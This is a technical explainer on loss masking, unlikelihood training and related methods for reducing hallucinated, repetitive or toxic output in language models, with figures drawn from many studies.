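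On 177 questions about new topics, the share of correct sentences was 49.2% before training, 68.4% after ordinary DPO and 77.5% after Mask-DPO. The checker that labeled the training data also produced these scores. FactScore, a separate evaluation method, gave 19.4%, 23.4% and 25.6%, so Mask-DPO's advantage over ordinary DPO shrank from 9.1 points to 2.1.

Mask-DPO also made the model generate fewer claims. In biographies, the average number of false claims fell from 31.6 to 15.2, but correct claims fell too, from 16.8 to 12.2.

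In another test, Gu and colleagues let the model read a reference document when it wrote the preferred responses but not when it wrote the rejected ones. Training on these pairs lowered the score to 39.4%, below that of the original model. The number of correct sentences in the test answers rose from 461 to 877, but the number of false ones rose from 476 to 1,347. Gu and colleagues suggest that the difference between the two prompts caused the drop. Alternatively, the documents may have supplied true facts that the model didn't know, so it learned to give detailed answers that it couldn't support from memory. A mask based only on whether claims are true wouldn't prevent this.

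### Training on facts that are new to the model

Gekhman and colleagues (2024) tested this concern in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* by fine-tuning Google's PaLM 2-S on questions about single facts, such as who founded an organization. Before fine-tuning, they collected 170 answers to each question from the base model, using ten different prompts, and classed a fact as unknown if every answer was wrong. They then varied the share of unknown facts in the fine-tuning data while keeping its size fixed.

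The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. When training stopped at the best validation score, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, the model had learned few of the unknown facts, and leaving them out of the data made almost no difference. After 50 passes it had learned them all, and its accuracy on other questions had fallen. When half of the data consisted of unknown facts, accuracy fell from 43.0% at the best validation score to 38.8% after 50 passes. When all of the data did, accuracy on the questions the base model knew best fell from 95.6% to 55.8%.

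Gekhman and colleagues summarized the relationship as

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 · K − 8.3 · U

where K and U are the numbers of known and unknown examples that the model has learned, each divided by the size of the dataset. Learning an unknown fact therefore hurt about as much as learning a known one helped.

If only the answer counts toward the loss, leaving out an example has nearly the same effect as masking its answer. Models trained for 50 passes without the unknown examples avoided most of the decline, which is good evidence that masking unknown facts can prevent it. Stopping early also prevented most of the decline, and it didn't require identifying the unknown facts.

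Studies disagree about the cause. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024) found that a model's wrong answers to unfamiliar questions tend to resemble the answers in unfamiliar training examples, which suggests that the model learns a habit of answering without knowledge. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, reproduced the decline in a small Qwen model, at about 15 points, but found evidence for a different explanation. They taught models invented facts about places with either realistic names ("Bergadena") or random identifiers ("Loc_fcfb42"). Both should teach a habit of answering without knowledge, but the realistic names caused models to forget facts about real places, while the identifiers caused almost no forgetting, even with a million new facts. Kaplan and colleagues conclude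 that new facts mainly interfere with stored facts about similar things.

Both explanations could be right, because Kaplan and colleagues measure errors on questions the model could answer before fine-tuning, while the 2024 study measures errors on questions outside the model's knowledge.

If interference is the problem, a developer can train on new facts instead of masking them. Kaplan and colleagues penalized the model for moving away from the predictions of an earlier copy of itself. This reduced the decline from about 15 points to 2, while the model learned almost as many new facts.

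### Text that follows a masked claim

Suppose the bridge summary continues, "Bridges that old need frequent inspections." A checker that evaluates each claim separately may accept this sentence, since it is true of 90-year-old bridges. The model then trains on it with the masked age still in the context, and so is trained to build on an unsupported claim. Yuan and colleagues also found that wrong words in the context do harm that a loss mask doesn't prevent.

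*PRISM* (Xu, Zheng and Song, 2026) addresses this by passing risk scores from one sentence to the next. Each sentence gets a score between 0 and 1. If it depends directly on an earlier sentence with a higher score, it takes that score instead, so the sentence about old bridges would take the score of the sentence with the made-up age. PRISM also penalizes the model for predicting risky tokens with high confidence.

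Masking doubtful facts without this penalty didn't help. On Qwen3-4B, the average score on three factual tests was 73.84 with the mask alone, 74.01 with ordinary fine-tuning and 74.49 with the full method. These differences are small, and the tests gave the model passages to draw on, so the scores are weak evidence of whether it invents facts from memory. Xu and colleagues did not separately test the effect of passing on risk.

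The text after a masked claim can also correct it. Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues (2026), in *Do I Really Know?*, trained models to answer a question, answer a related checking question, then answer the original question again and judge whether their two answers agree. If they do, the model gives its answer; otherwise it abstains. Training examples in which the first answer was wrong ended in an abstention. The researchers masked the wrong answers but trained on the judgment and the abstention.

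The table shows results for four of the eight models on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. Each cell gives the percentages of correct and wrong answers, and the model abstained on the rest.

| Model | Before training | Trained without mask | Trained with wrong answers masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 58.5 / 40.8 | 49.3 / 13.2 | 54.4 / 17.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 77.0 / 22.0 | 70.5 / 6.6 | 74.3 / 9.7 |
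| Llama-3.2-3B | 63.5 / 21.4 | 60.5 / 14.9 | 62.3 / 12.4 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.8 / 23.1 | 70.8 / 10.1 | 72.0 / 8.8 |

Most of the reduction in wrong answers came from learning to check, with or without the mask. The mask increased the share of correct answers in all eight models, but it also increased the share of wrong answers in five. It made most models abstain less. Perhaps models trained without the mask learned to write wrong first answers even to questions they could have answered, and then abstained when the check failed.

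### Deleting, rewriting and expressing doubt

Deleting or rewriting a claim removes it both as a target and as context, so later sentences can't build on it. The main difficulty is producing good text. For example, *FactPEGASUS* (2022), a summarization method, removes names and other entities that don't match anything in the article, which can leave sentences ungrammatical.

*Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler et al., 2026) compares several ways of limiting training answers to what the model already knows. In the paper's own method, Recall Rewrite, a second model splits each answer into claims and writes five questions about each one. The base model answers every question twice. A claim counts as known if at least two questions get a supporting answer and no more than two get a contradicting one. The second model then rewrites the answer without the unknown claims, or replaces it with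 a refusal if too little remains.

Qwen3-4B was fine-tuned on 3,468 examples and then asked to write biographies of 500 people. The counts of unsupported claims below are calculated from the other published figures.

| Training answers | Refusals | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Share supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | 5,061 | about 9,000 | 36.0% |
| Base model's own answers | 6 | 5,066 | about 9,800 | 34.0% |
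| Low-confidence claims deleted | 3 | 5,043 | about 6,100 | 45.1% |
| Base model's answers, checked against Wikipedia | 6 | 3,663 | about 5,000 | 42.3% |
| Recall Rewrite | 252 | 2,561 | about 2,000 | 56.2% |

Deleting low-confidence claims removed about a third of the unsupported claims while losing almost no supported ones. Recall Rewrite removed far more, but the model refused half of the requests. When it answered, it gave about ten supported claims per biography, the same as after ordinary fine-tuning, and eight unsupported ones instead of 18. Some of that improvement may come from answering only about better-known people. Becker and colleagues did not test a loss mask on the same claims, so their results don't directly compare masking with rewriting.

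Masking a claim also gives the model no example of admitting ignorance. Gekhman and colleagues supplied such examples by changing the training answers to "I don't know" for questions the model couldn't already answer. Accuracy on the questions the model answered rose from 43.0% to 61.8%, and no longer fell with further training. But the model answered only 58.7% of the questions. As a share of all questions, wrong answers fell from 57% to about 22%, and correct ones from 43% to about 36%.

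A model can also lose the ability to decline questions if its training data contains no examples of declining. *Know the Unknown* (2024) describes a model that was trained to reject questions it couldn't answer, then trained further on HotpotQA, which has no such questions. Afterward, it handled only 20.9% of unknown questions correctly, although it scored 66.7% on a separate test of recognizing uncertainty. Masking unverified statements could have the same effect, because it leaves only confident statements as training targets.

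Some methods keep the doubtful claim and add a warning. *Navigating the Helpfulness-Truthfulness Trade-Off with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning* (Wu, Ni and colleagues, 2025) trains models to express their uncertainty at the end of a response. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) adds a special "I don't know" token after answers the model never gets right on its own. A claim with a warning gives the reader more information than a refusal, but the model is still trained to write the claim before expressing any doubt.

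### How the checker's errors affect the mask

Goyal and Durrett's checker found 83.9% of the unsupported words in a set of annotated summaries, and 62.0% of the words it flagged were unsupported. Suppose 300 of every 1,000 words in the training summaries are unsupported. At these rates, the checker would flag about 406 words, 252 of them unsupported and 154 supported. The model would still train on the other 48 unsupported words. These rates may be optimistic, because Goyal and Durrett chose this version of the checker by its performance on the test data.

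A checker may also fail on new kinds of text. The type of checker that Goyal and Durrett used for the mask reached 78.7% accuracy on XSum summaries, where guessing would give 50%. On summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, their best XSum-trained checker reached 55.9%. Similarly, the results of checking what a model knows apply only to that model. Altinisik and colleagues found that a model abstained too rarely after training on examples generated by a model from a different family.

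A checker's mistakes do less harm with masking than with some alternatives. If the checker wrongly rejects a true claim, masking only removes some training signal, while relabeling the answer as "I don't know" trains the model to give that response to a question it could answer correctly. The lost signal can still matter if the errors follow a pattern. For example, a checker that often rejects paraphrases would leave mostly copied wording as training targets.

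A more reliable check makes it safer to train a model against false statements instead of only masking them. *LLM Ghostbusters* (2026) addresses code that refers to nonexistent software packages. Checking whether a package exists is much easier than verifying a claim in a biography. The paper's method raises the probability of real package names, lowers the probability of invented ones, and applies a weaker loss to all other tokens to keep the model close to its original behavior. With a checker as unreliable as Goyal and Durrett's, the same method would also lower the probability of many correct words.

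## Penalising bad spans with unlikelihood training

Masking a false claim does not directly train the model to stop writing it. To make the claim less likely, a developer can use unlikelihood training, which replaces the ordinary loss on a bad token with a loss that falls as the token's probability falls. The bad text stays in the context, as it does under a loss mask.

### The loss and its gradient

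If the model gives a bad token probability p, the unlikelihood loss is

L = −ln(1 − p)

This is 0 when p = 0, 0.92 when p = 0.6 and 4.6 when p = 0.99.

The model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores to probabilities with the softmax function, which raises e to each score and divides by the total. Raising the bad token's score increases p at the rate p(1 − p), and raising p increases the loss at the rate 1/(1 − p), so the loss grows at the rate p. Raising the score of another token, with probability q, lowers p at the rate p · q and the loss at the rate p · q / (1 − p). A gradient step moves each score in the direction that lowers the loss:

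push on the bad token = −p

push on any other token = p · q / (1 − p)

Suppose a training text names Sydney as the capital of Australia. Just before the word "Sydney", the model gives Sydney a probability of 0.6, Melbourne 0.3 and Canberra 0.1.

| Treatment of "Sydney" | Push on Sydney (0.6) | Push on Melbourne (0.3) | Push on Canberra (0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | +0.4 | −0.3 | −0.1 |
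| Loss mask | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reversed loss | −0.4 | +0.3 | +0.1 |
| Unlikelihood loss | −0.6 | +0.45 | +0.15 |

Melbourne gets three times Canberra's push because it started with three times the probability. Adding the full unlikelihood pushes to the scores would change the probabilities to 0.36 for Sydney, 0.51 for Melbourne and 0.13 for Canberra. The model's most likely answer would then be Melbourne, which is also wrong, because the penalty includes the information that Sydney is wrong but not which answer is right.

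If the developer knows the right answer, they can also train the model on it at the same position. Adding the ordinary loss on "Canberra" gives pushes of −1.2 on the penalized token, +0.15 on "Melbourne" and +1.05 on "Canberra". "Melbourne" still rises a little because, when the two losses have equal weight, every other token rises if the penalized token's probability is above 0.5.

The unlikelihood loss and the reversed loss differ most when the bad token is either very likely or very unlikely.

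| Probability of the bad token | Unlikelihood push | Reversed-loss push |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | −0.99 | −0.01 |
| 0.60 | −0.60 | −0.40 |
| 0.01 | −0.01 | −0.99 |

The unlikelihood loss pushes a bad token's probability down hardest when the model gives that token a high probability, and hardly at all once the probability is low. The reversed loss does the opposite, so it still pushes at nearly full strength when there is almost no probability left to remove.

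The penalty adds little where ordinary training is already removing the same mistakes, because its push fades. In *Structural Automata for Neural Semantic Parsing*, Zhang (2026) trained a small Qwen model to translate sentences into a formal notation for their meaning. A program checked the model's 32 most likely next tokens at each position, and the loss penalized the total probability of those that broke the notation's rules. After a tenth of training, the penalty had raised scores by 3.6 to 11.0 points, but the advantage then shrank. With limited training data, the ordinary loss alone cut the probability of rule-breaking tokens from 14% to below 2% within the first sixth of training.

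Zhang also describes a different kind of mask, which removes the forbidden tokens from the softmax before computing the loss. These tokens get no gradient, so the model doesn't learn to avoid them and still needs the mask when it generates text.

### Repetition and contradiction

Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, introduced the method to stop language models from repeating themselves. In one example, a model begins listing languages and then writes "Portuguese" over and over. They trained a transformer on Wikipedia articles and tried two penalties. The token penalty applied at every position to all earlier words except the correct next one. For the sequence penalty, the model wrote its own continuations, and the loss penalized words in any phrase the model had already used.

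The table shows what share of the four-word sequences in the model's continuations were repeats. Greedy search always picks the most likely next word, while beam search compares several partial continuations at once.

| Training | Repeats, greedy search | Repeats, beam search | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 44.2% | 52.3% | 25.64 |
| Token penalty | 28.3% | 33.6% | 26.91 |
| Sequence penalty | 13.7% | 1.9% | 25.42 |
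| Both penalties | 5.8% | 1.3% | 26.72 |

The sequence penalty needed only 1,500 updates. Crowdworkers comparing continuations preferred the model with both penalties to the ordinary one 82% of the time. A loss mask could hardly have solved this problem, because repetition was rare in the human text used for training, at a rate of 0.6%, whereas the penalty applied to mistakes the model produced.

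In *Don't Say That!*, Li, Roller and colleagues (2019) used the same loss to reduce contradictions in dialogue. They trained a chat model on pairs of statements, applying the ordinary loss to replies consistent with the first statement and the unlikelihood loss to every token of replies that contradicted it. Before this training, contradictions had a perplexity of 12.5 and neutral replies 36.7, so contradictions were easier for the model to predict, perhaps because they often reuse words from the earlier statement. After training, the perplexity of contradictions was 248.9, while that of neutral replies had risen only to 39.4. When a neutral reply was compared with a contradiction, the neutral one had the lower perplexity 78% of the time, up from 18%.

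Unlikelihood training raised the perplexity of "I love running" from 25.5 to 226.9 when the speaker had already said they did not like running, but lowered it from 26.2 to 3.1 when they had said they did. The model had therefore learned to take the context into account, not simply to avoid certain sentences.

Unlikelihood training also raised the perplexity of one group of valid replies from 17.5 to 26.6. These replies followed from the first statement but had not appeared in the same conversation. In a second test with full conversations, the perplexity of such replies fell slightly, from 23.3 to 21.5, so the harm was not inevitable. The perplexity of contradictions rose from 35.9 to 63.5 in that test, a smaller gain than in the first.

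### Unlikelihood compared with filtering and markers

In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) tested the penalty by pretraining models of 124 million parameters on 3.32 billion tokens. They had three separate goals: less toxic text, less personal information, and Python code that follows a standard style guide. Automatic scorers rated each sentence or line of code. In unlikelihood training, segments that scored above a threshold got the ordinary loss and the rest got the penalty. The researchers compared this with filtering, which dropped whole documents with poor average scores, and conditional training, which put a "good" or "bad" marker token before each segment. With the conditionally trained models, they started generation with the "good" marker.

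Conditional training gave the best overall balance between reducing unwanted text and preserving language ability. It cut the average toxicity score from 0.0141 to 0.0011 and roughly matched ordinary training on tests of language ability. Filtering also reduced unwanted text substantially, but it reduced ability more on two of the three tasks.

The results for unlikelihood training varied much more. It reduced toxicity significantly, and the unlikelihood model was by far the most robust when another model searched for prompts that would provoke toxic replies. But it had very low accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage. In the personal information experiments, it predicted last words as well as ordinary training did, but leaked only slightly less information and was the least robust to hostile prompts. On code, it barely improved style and consistently scored lowest at solving programming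 problems.

One possible reason is that insults draw on a fairly small vocabulary, so penalizing one insult also makes many others less likely, while penalizing one phone number has little effect on others. The detector for personal information also flagged names of people, places and organizations, which are necessary in ordinary text.

Of the methods Korbak and colleagues tested, the closest to loss masking multiplied the loss on each segment by a weight that shrank as the segment's score got worse. This improved the scores only slightly but significantly reduced the models' abilities. The researchers did not test a loss mask, and fully masking the worst segments might have a different effect.

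### Innocent words in a bad span

Most words in a bad sentence are ordinary. Suppose a developer penalizes every token of "I love running" as a contradiction, and the model gives "I" a probability of 0.8, "love" 0.05 and "running" 0.5. The pushes are −0.8, −0.05 and −0.5. "Love", the word that makes the sentence a contradiction, gets the smallest push, and "I", which would also begin many good replies, gets the largest.

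Training on good replies in the same context counteracts this, because it raises the probability of "I" again. Li and colleagues had many such replies. A developer who has only bad examples doesn't get this correction.

Pei, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Negative Self-Distillation*, try to penalize only the tokens that matter. They ask a model to write an instruction that would make it reason badly about a given math problem, such as an instruction to act as a careless reasoner. They then compare each token's probability with and without the instruction. They penalize a token only if the instruction makes it more likely, in proportion to the increase. Punctuation and grammatical words mostly receive little or no penalty because their probabilities hardly change.

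Pei and colleagues also replace the unlikelihood loss with 1/(2 − p), which stays between 0.5 and 1. At p = 0.99, this reduces the gradient on the token's score from 0.99 to about 0.01. They justify the change partly by the danger of exploding gradients, but although the unlikelihood loss grows without limit as p approaches 1, its gradient on the token's score never exceeds 1. The more convincing reason is that a typical text has many confident, harmless tokens, and the unlikelihood loss gives each of them nearly the maximum gradient. The full method raised average scores on seven math benchmarks by 2.3 to 7.5 points, depending on model size.

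*Pivot-SD* (2026) applies unlikelihood training only to selected tokens of a failed attempt, since the rest often contains valid syntax or correct algebra. Mask-DPO similarly does not penalise the correct sentences in a rejected response.

### Good answers that resemble bad ones

The Sydney example assumes that training can change each score separately. In a real model, all the scores depend on the same hidden state and parameters, so lowering one token's score can also lower the scores of similar tokens.

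Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, studied this in DPO, which raises the probability of a preferred response relative to a rejected one. The preferred response's own probability can still fall, which they call likelihood displacement. In one experiment, they trained small models on a single prompt with one-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No", averaged over ten runs, fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, while "Yes" became much more likely.

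A simplified model with a single hidden number h shows how this can happen. Let each word's score be h times a fixed value: −2 for "Never", −1 for "No" and +2 for "Yes". To widen the gap between "No" and "Never", training has to increase h. Raising h by 1 lowers the score of "Never" by 2 and that of "No" by 1, but it also raises the score of "Yes" by 2. When training compares "No" with "Never", what they have in common cancels out, and increasing the remaining difference can raise the score of a word with the opposite meaning.

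The same effect made chat models less safe. Razin and colleagues had Llama-3-8B-Instruct write two responses to each unsafe request, then trained it to prefer refusals. For over 70% of the requests, both responses were refusals, so the model learned to prefer one refusal to another. Its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%.

They measured how similar the model's hidden states were for the two responses in each pair and kept only the 5% of pairs that differed most. This prevented the drop. Adding an ordinary loss on the preferred response also prevented it, but filtering the data raised refusal rates more. DPO differs from unlikelihood training, so these results don't show how often the unlikelihood loss would cause such harm, but the underlying problem, that similar outputs share parameters, applies to both.

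### Negative examples in reinforcement learning

In GRPO, a widely used form of reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to each question. All the tokens in an answer get the same advantage, so GRPO also penalises the correct steps in a wrong answer.

*On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (Deng, Ren and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of counting the odd primes below 30. One wrong answer lists all the primes correctly and sets up the right comparison, but leaves 29 out of the final list and arrives at eight instead of nine. Penalizing the whole answer also discourages the words "odd", "prime" and "intersection", which the correct solution needs. For some questions, a single training step on both right and wrong answers raised the probability of the right ones only slightly, or lowered it. Masking the wrong answers often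 made the increase several times larger.

Masking them nevertheless gave worse final results. The table shows the average score of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on five math benchmarks.

| Treatment of wrong answers | Average score |
|---|---|
| Before training | 19.10 |
| All tokens masked | 39.84 |
| All tokens penalized | 41.14 |
| Penalty removed or reduced on tokens that hurt right answers | 41.94 |

These differences are small. One extra correct answer on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, accounts for most of the 0.8-point gain from the selective penalty. The selective penalty also beat the full one in four other comparisons, by 0.9 to 2.4 points, which makes its advantage more credible.

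Agents that use search can suffer more serious damage. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) describes pairs of nearly identical attempts, one right and one wrong, that receive opposite updates. It also finds that long, improbable wrong attempts can dominate the gradient. The reinforcement learning update resembles a reversed loss on the tokens the model wrote, so each improbable token gets a large update. *ResRL* (2026) likewise attributes the problem to interference between the gradients from right and wrong answers, and reweights the updates to reduce it.

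Dropping the negative examples would also lose something useful. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on either only its right answers or only its wrong ones. The table gives results on the MATH benchmark.

| Training | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 |
| Right answers only | 74.1 | 91.2 |
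| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 96.9 |
| Both, with GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 |

A model trained only to avoid wrong answers improved almost as much as one trained on both right and wrong answers. It could also still solve nearly every problem at least once in 256 attempts, whereas training only on right answers reduced this ability. *e3* (2025) reports that negative gradients move probability from short wrong answers to a wider range of alternatives.

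The Sydney example helps explain both the success and its limits. Penalizing a wrong answer helps if the model's other likely answers are often right. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could already solve 96.9% of the problems at least once, so the probability taken from wrong answers could move to right ones. Zhu and colleagues also conclude that the penalty refines what a model already knows. With a weaker model, or a question whose right answer the model hardly ever gives, the same penalty might mostly replace one mistake with another.

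Penalties in reinforcement learning have another advantage over penalties on a fixed collection of bad text. The model seldom generates tokens to which it assigns low probability, so those tokens are seldom penalised, and the updates mostly stop once the model no longer makes the mistake. The update from penalising a token is also small when the token's probability is close to 1. This protects the grammatical words that the model predicts with high probability, which unlikelihood training pushes down hardest. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) therefore recommends keeping negative responses but judging the influence of each token individually.

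### When a penalty needs better labels than a mask

A mask leaves out a lesson, while a penalty teaches the opposite one. The two therefore respond differently to a detector's mistakes. Suppose one particular word always comes next in a certain context. If a examples get the ordinary loss and b get the unlikelihood loss, the total is

L = −a · ln p − b · ln(1 − p)

which is lowest at p = a / (a + b). If the b examples are masked instead, only the first term remains, and training pushes p toward 1.

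| 100 examples of the same next word | Probability with a mask | Probability with a penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Good word, 20 wrongly flagged | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Bad word, 20 missed | 1.0 | 0.2 |

The mask doesn't make the good word less likely, but the 20 missed examples are enough to teach the model the bad one. The penalty limits the damage from missed examples but makes the good word less likely. In real text, several words can usually come next, so the differences are less extreme, but false alarms are still the bigger risk with a penalty, and missed cases are the bigger risk with a mask.

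Zhang's rule-checking program is a good basis for a penalty because it accepted every correct example in the development and test data. A developer with a less reliable detector can give the penalty less weight. At a quarter of the full weight, the good word in the table would settle at 0.94 instead of 0.8, but the bad word would settle at 0.5 instead of 0.2.

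## Toxic text read but not imitated

Loss masks and unlikelihood training both keep bad text in the model's input. Developers more commonly filter insults, threats and other toxic text out of the pretraining data, but keeping it may be useful, because a model that moderates a forum or answers an abusive user has to recognize abuse without copying it. *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data* (Wang, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) introduces a training method based on this idea, called SLUNG (Selective Loss to Understand but Not Generate).

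### What filtering toxic text costs

*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) cites a finding that 4.3% of GPT-2's training documents scored at least 0.5 on Perspective API, which automatically rates text from 0 (not toxic) to 1 (toxic). Developers often remove such documents because a model trained on them learns some of the structure of toxic language.

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, pretrained 1.5-billion-parameter models on different versions of C4, a collection of web pages, leaving out documents above a chosen toxicity score. They measured how well each model recognized toxic text after fine-tuning for that task and, separately, how much toxic text it wrote. The table gives changes relative to a model pretrained on all of C4.

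| Documents removed | Share of C4 kept | Recognition | Toxic generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score above 0.9 | 94.9% | −0.9% | −9.0% |
| Score above 0.7 | 85.8% | −1.6% | −23.8% |
| Score above 0.5 | 75.8% | −1.8% | −35.0% |
| Score above 0.3 | 60.8% | −5.2% | −52.1% |
| Score below 0.06 | 92.2% | +1.4% | +15.6% |

The strictest filter halved toxic generation and lowered average recognition by a fairly small amount, but most of the loss was on hard cases. On the harder of two test sets that people had written to fool classifiers, the score dropped from 84.2 to 75.6, compared with a drop from 91.1 to 90.2 on the Toxigen dataset. Removing the least toxic documents gave the best recognition on every test. The losses probably weren't caused by having less training data, because a filter for text quality removed more than half of C4 and raised recognition by 1.8%.

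Adding toxic text to pretraining data can make a model more toxic at first but make the toxicity easier to remove later. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) pretrained OLMo 1B, a small model with openly published data and code, on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of text from the forum 4chan. The models got steadily better at recognizing toxic text as the 4chan share rose from 0% to 25%. The model with 10% initially wrote more toxic text than the clean model, scoring 46.1 out of 100 compared with 31.2 on RealToxicityPrompts, a set of unfinished texts that tend to draw toxic continuations. After preference training with DPO, its score fell to 13.0, compared with 29.7 for the clean model after the same training.

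In *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026), removing all toxic sentences from the training data reduced small models' social bias and slightly lowered their performance. Removing the same number of harmless sentences lowered performance equally but reduced bias less. However, the survey *Data Management For Training Large Language Models* (2023) reports that detoxifying the data can marginalize minority dialects and mentions of minority identities.

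The drop in recognition may be specific to text like insults. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) found that models trained without medical text could recognize it almost as well as ordinary models. Its explanation is that these models only have to tell familiar tokens from unfamiliar ones, whereas a model trained without toxic text has seen most of the same words in harmless uses.

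### How SLUNG is supposed to teach recognition

In SLUNG, a classifier first labels every token as high-risk or low-risk. Low-risk tokens get the ordinary loss, while high-risk tokens get either a loss mask or the unlikelihood loss.

Suppose a forum thread contains "You're a moron. Please keep it civil." and the classifier labels the first sentence as high-risk. The masked version never trains the model to write "moron", only to write "Please keep it civil" after it. The model can predict that reply better if its hidden states at "moron" represent the word as an insult, and the gradient from the reply can train the model to represent it that way.

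Wang and colleagues overstate the effect when they say that predicting the harmless text forces the model to understand the toxic text. How much the model learns depends on how often harmless text responds to the toxic text before it. If the reply had been "Anyway, the game starts at nine", recognizing the insult would hardly have helped the model predict that. If the insult had ended the document, masked training would have taught the model nothing about it.

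The incorrect words that Yuan and colleagues masked still did harm as context, but a real insult often helps a model predict the reply.

### Five ways to train on the same Reddit threads

In the first experiment, Wang and colleagues trained a nearly finished checkpoint of OLMo 1B on its last 4 billion tokens, but replaced about 5% of them with 212 million tokens from Reddit documents. The rest came from Dolma, the model's regular training corpus, which its developers had filtered for toxicity. The Reddit documents had failed that filter, though many of their sentences were harmless. A classifier scored each sentence, and the researchers sorted the tokens into three groups by score.

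| Training | Not toxic (97 million tokens) | Possibly toxic (81 million) | Definitely toxic (34 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | absent | absent | absent |
| Low-risk baseline | full loss | absent | absent |
| Toxic baseline | full loss | full loss | full loss |
| Masked SLUNG | full loss | zero loss | zero loss |
| Unlikelihood SLUNG | full loss | full loss | unlikelihood loss |

The control is the original finished model. The researchers repeated each of the other four conditions three times. They counted any sentence with a toxicity score above 0.0001 as at least possibly toxic, so the mask probably covered a lot of harmless text. They penalized only the definitely toxic sentences, because also penalizing the possibly toxic ones made the model slightly worse.

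To measure generation, they had each model continue 2,000 texts from RealToxicityPrompts, always picking the most likely next token, and scored the continuations for toxicity with Perspective API. To measure understanding, they used linear probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's hidden states. They trained each probe on 8,000 comments from CivilComments, a dataset of online comments labeled for toxicity, and tested it on 2,000 others. A probe's score is the chance that it gives a random toxic comment a higher toxicity rating than a random harmless one.

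The toxic baseline generated much more toxic text than any other model. The control generated the least, but probes on its hidden states were the worst at recognizing toxicity. Both versions of SLUNG generated much less toxic text than the toxic baseline and beat every other model on recognition. The pattern remained after instruction tuning on 150,000 examples, although recognition improved for all models.

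The low-risk baseline is the most useful comparison because it and masked SLUNG were both trained to predict the same kinds of harmless Reddit sentences, but only masked SLUNG could read the toxic sentences around them. The baseline recognized toxicity no better than the control did, so masked SLUNG's improvement came from reading toxic text, not from training on Reddit's style.

SLUNG also beat the toxic baseline, which was trained to predict all of the same text. This result is harder to explain. SLUNG may give the model extra information about which sentences are toxic, since the baseline never receives the classifier's labels. Under the unlikelihood loss, for example, the model does best if it can distinguish toxic sentences from others, because the loss penalizes predicting common words in toxic sentences and rewards predicting the same words elsewhere. Masking the same number of randomly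 chosen sentences would test whether the labels matter.

Penalizing toxic sentences made the model worse at predicting harmless ones. On unseen harmless Reddit documents, perplexity was 17.91 with the unlikelihood loss and 17.14 with the mask. It was 17.19 for the low-risk baseline, 17.41 for the toxic baseline and 18.78 for the control. On Dolma text, the four newly trained models were within 0.01 of each other. The penalty therefore hurt prediction in the kind of text where the toxic sentences had appeared, as expected, since most of the words in a penalized sentence are ordinary.

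In a smaller test with 1 billion training tokens and a single run per setting, Wang and colleagues varied the amount of toxic Reddit text from 20 to 320 million tokens. More toxic text improved recognition in both the masked model and the toxic baseline. It also increased toxic generation in both, but much less in the masked model. Part of the masked model's increase may come from toxic sentences that the classifier missed, since the model trains on those with the full loss.

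### Learning facts about authors without writing their names

The second experiment used a stand-in for copyrighted text, which a developer may want a model to know about but not reproduce. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo 1B on TOFU, a dataset of questions and answers about fictitious authors. They trained only on the answers and treated the authors' names as high-risk. One answer begins "Roshni Rahman is best known for her work in the genre of Chick Lit". With the name masked, the model is still trained to predict "Chick Lit" after reading "Roshni Rahman".

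They then asked the model the questions, and GPT-4o judged the answers. An answer counted as partly correct if it contained some correct information that wasn't in the question.

| Training | Answers with an author's name | Fully correct | Partly correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 3.5% | 15.5% |
| Full loss | 34.3% | 28.2% | 51.4% |
| Names masked | 4.1% | 20.8% | 44.0% |
| Names penalized | 1.5% | 22.3% | 43.6% |

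When asked what Rahman was best known for, the masked model answered that "she" was best known for writing Chick Lit, while the fully trained model repeated her name. These results are better evidence than the probes that a model can learn to use masked tokens, because the masked name was often the main link in the training text between a fact and its author. The rise from 3.5% to 20.8% fully correct answers would be hard to explain if the model had not used the names.

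The mask suppressed the names, but it also lowered the share of fully correct answers by about a quarter compared with the full loss. Some of this drop may be unavoidable, because a model that avoids names can't correctly answer a question that asks for one. The difference between masking and penalizing is too small to matter here. The accuracy figures also depend on GPT-4o's judgment, which the researchers compared with their own on only 15 responses.

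### Why a zero loss suppressed the names

The untrained model used names in 57.5% of its answers and the model trained with a loss mask in only 4.1%, even though the mask doesn't directly lower a name's probability. Wang and colleagues conclude that removing the incentive to write certain tokens is enough to discourage a model from writing them. That doesn't explain the drop, because the untrained model already copied names from the question, and removing an incentive would not by itself stop the copying.

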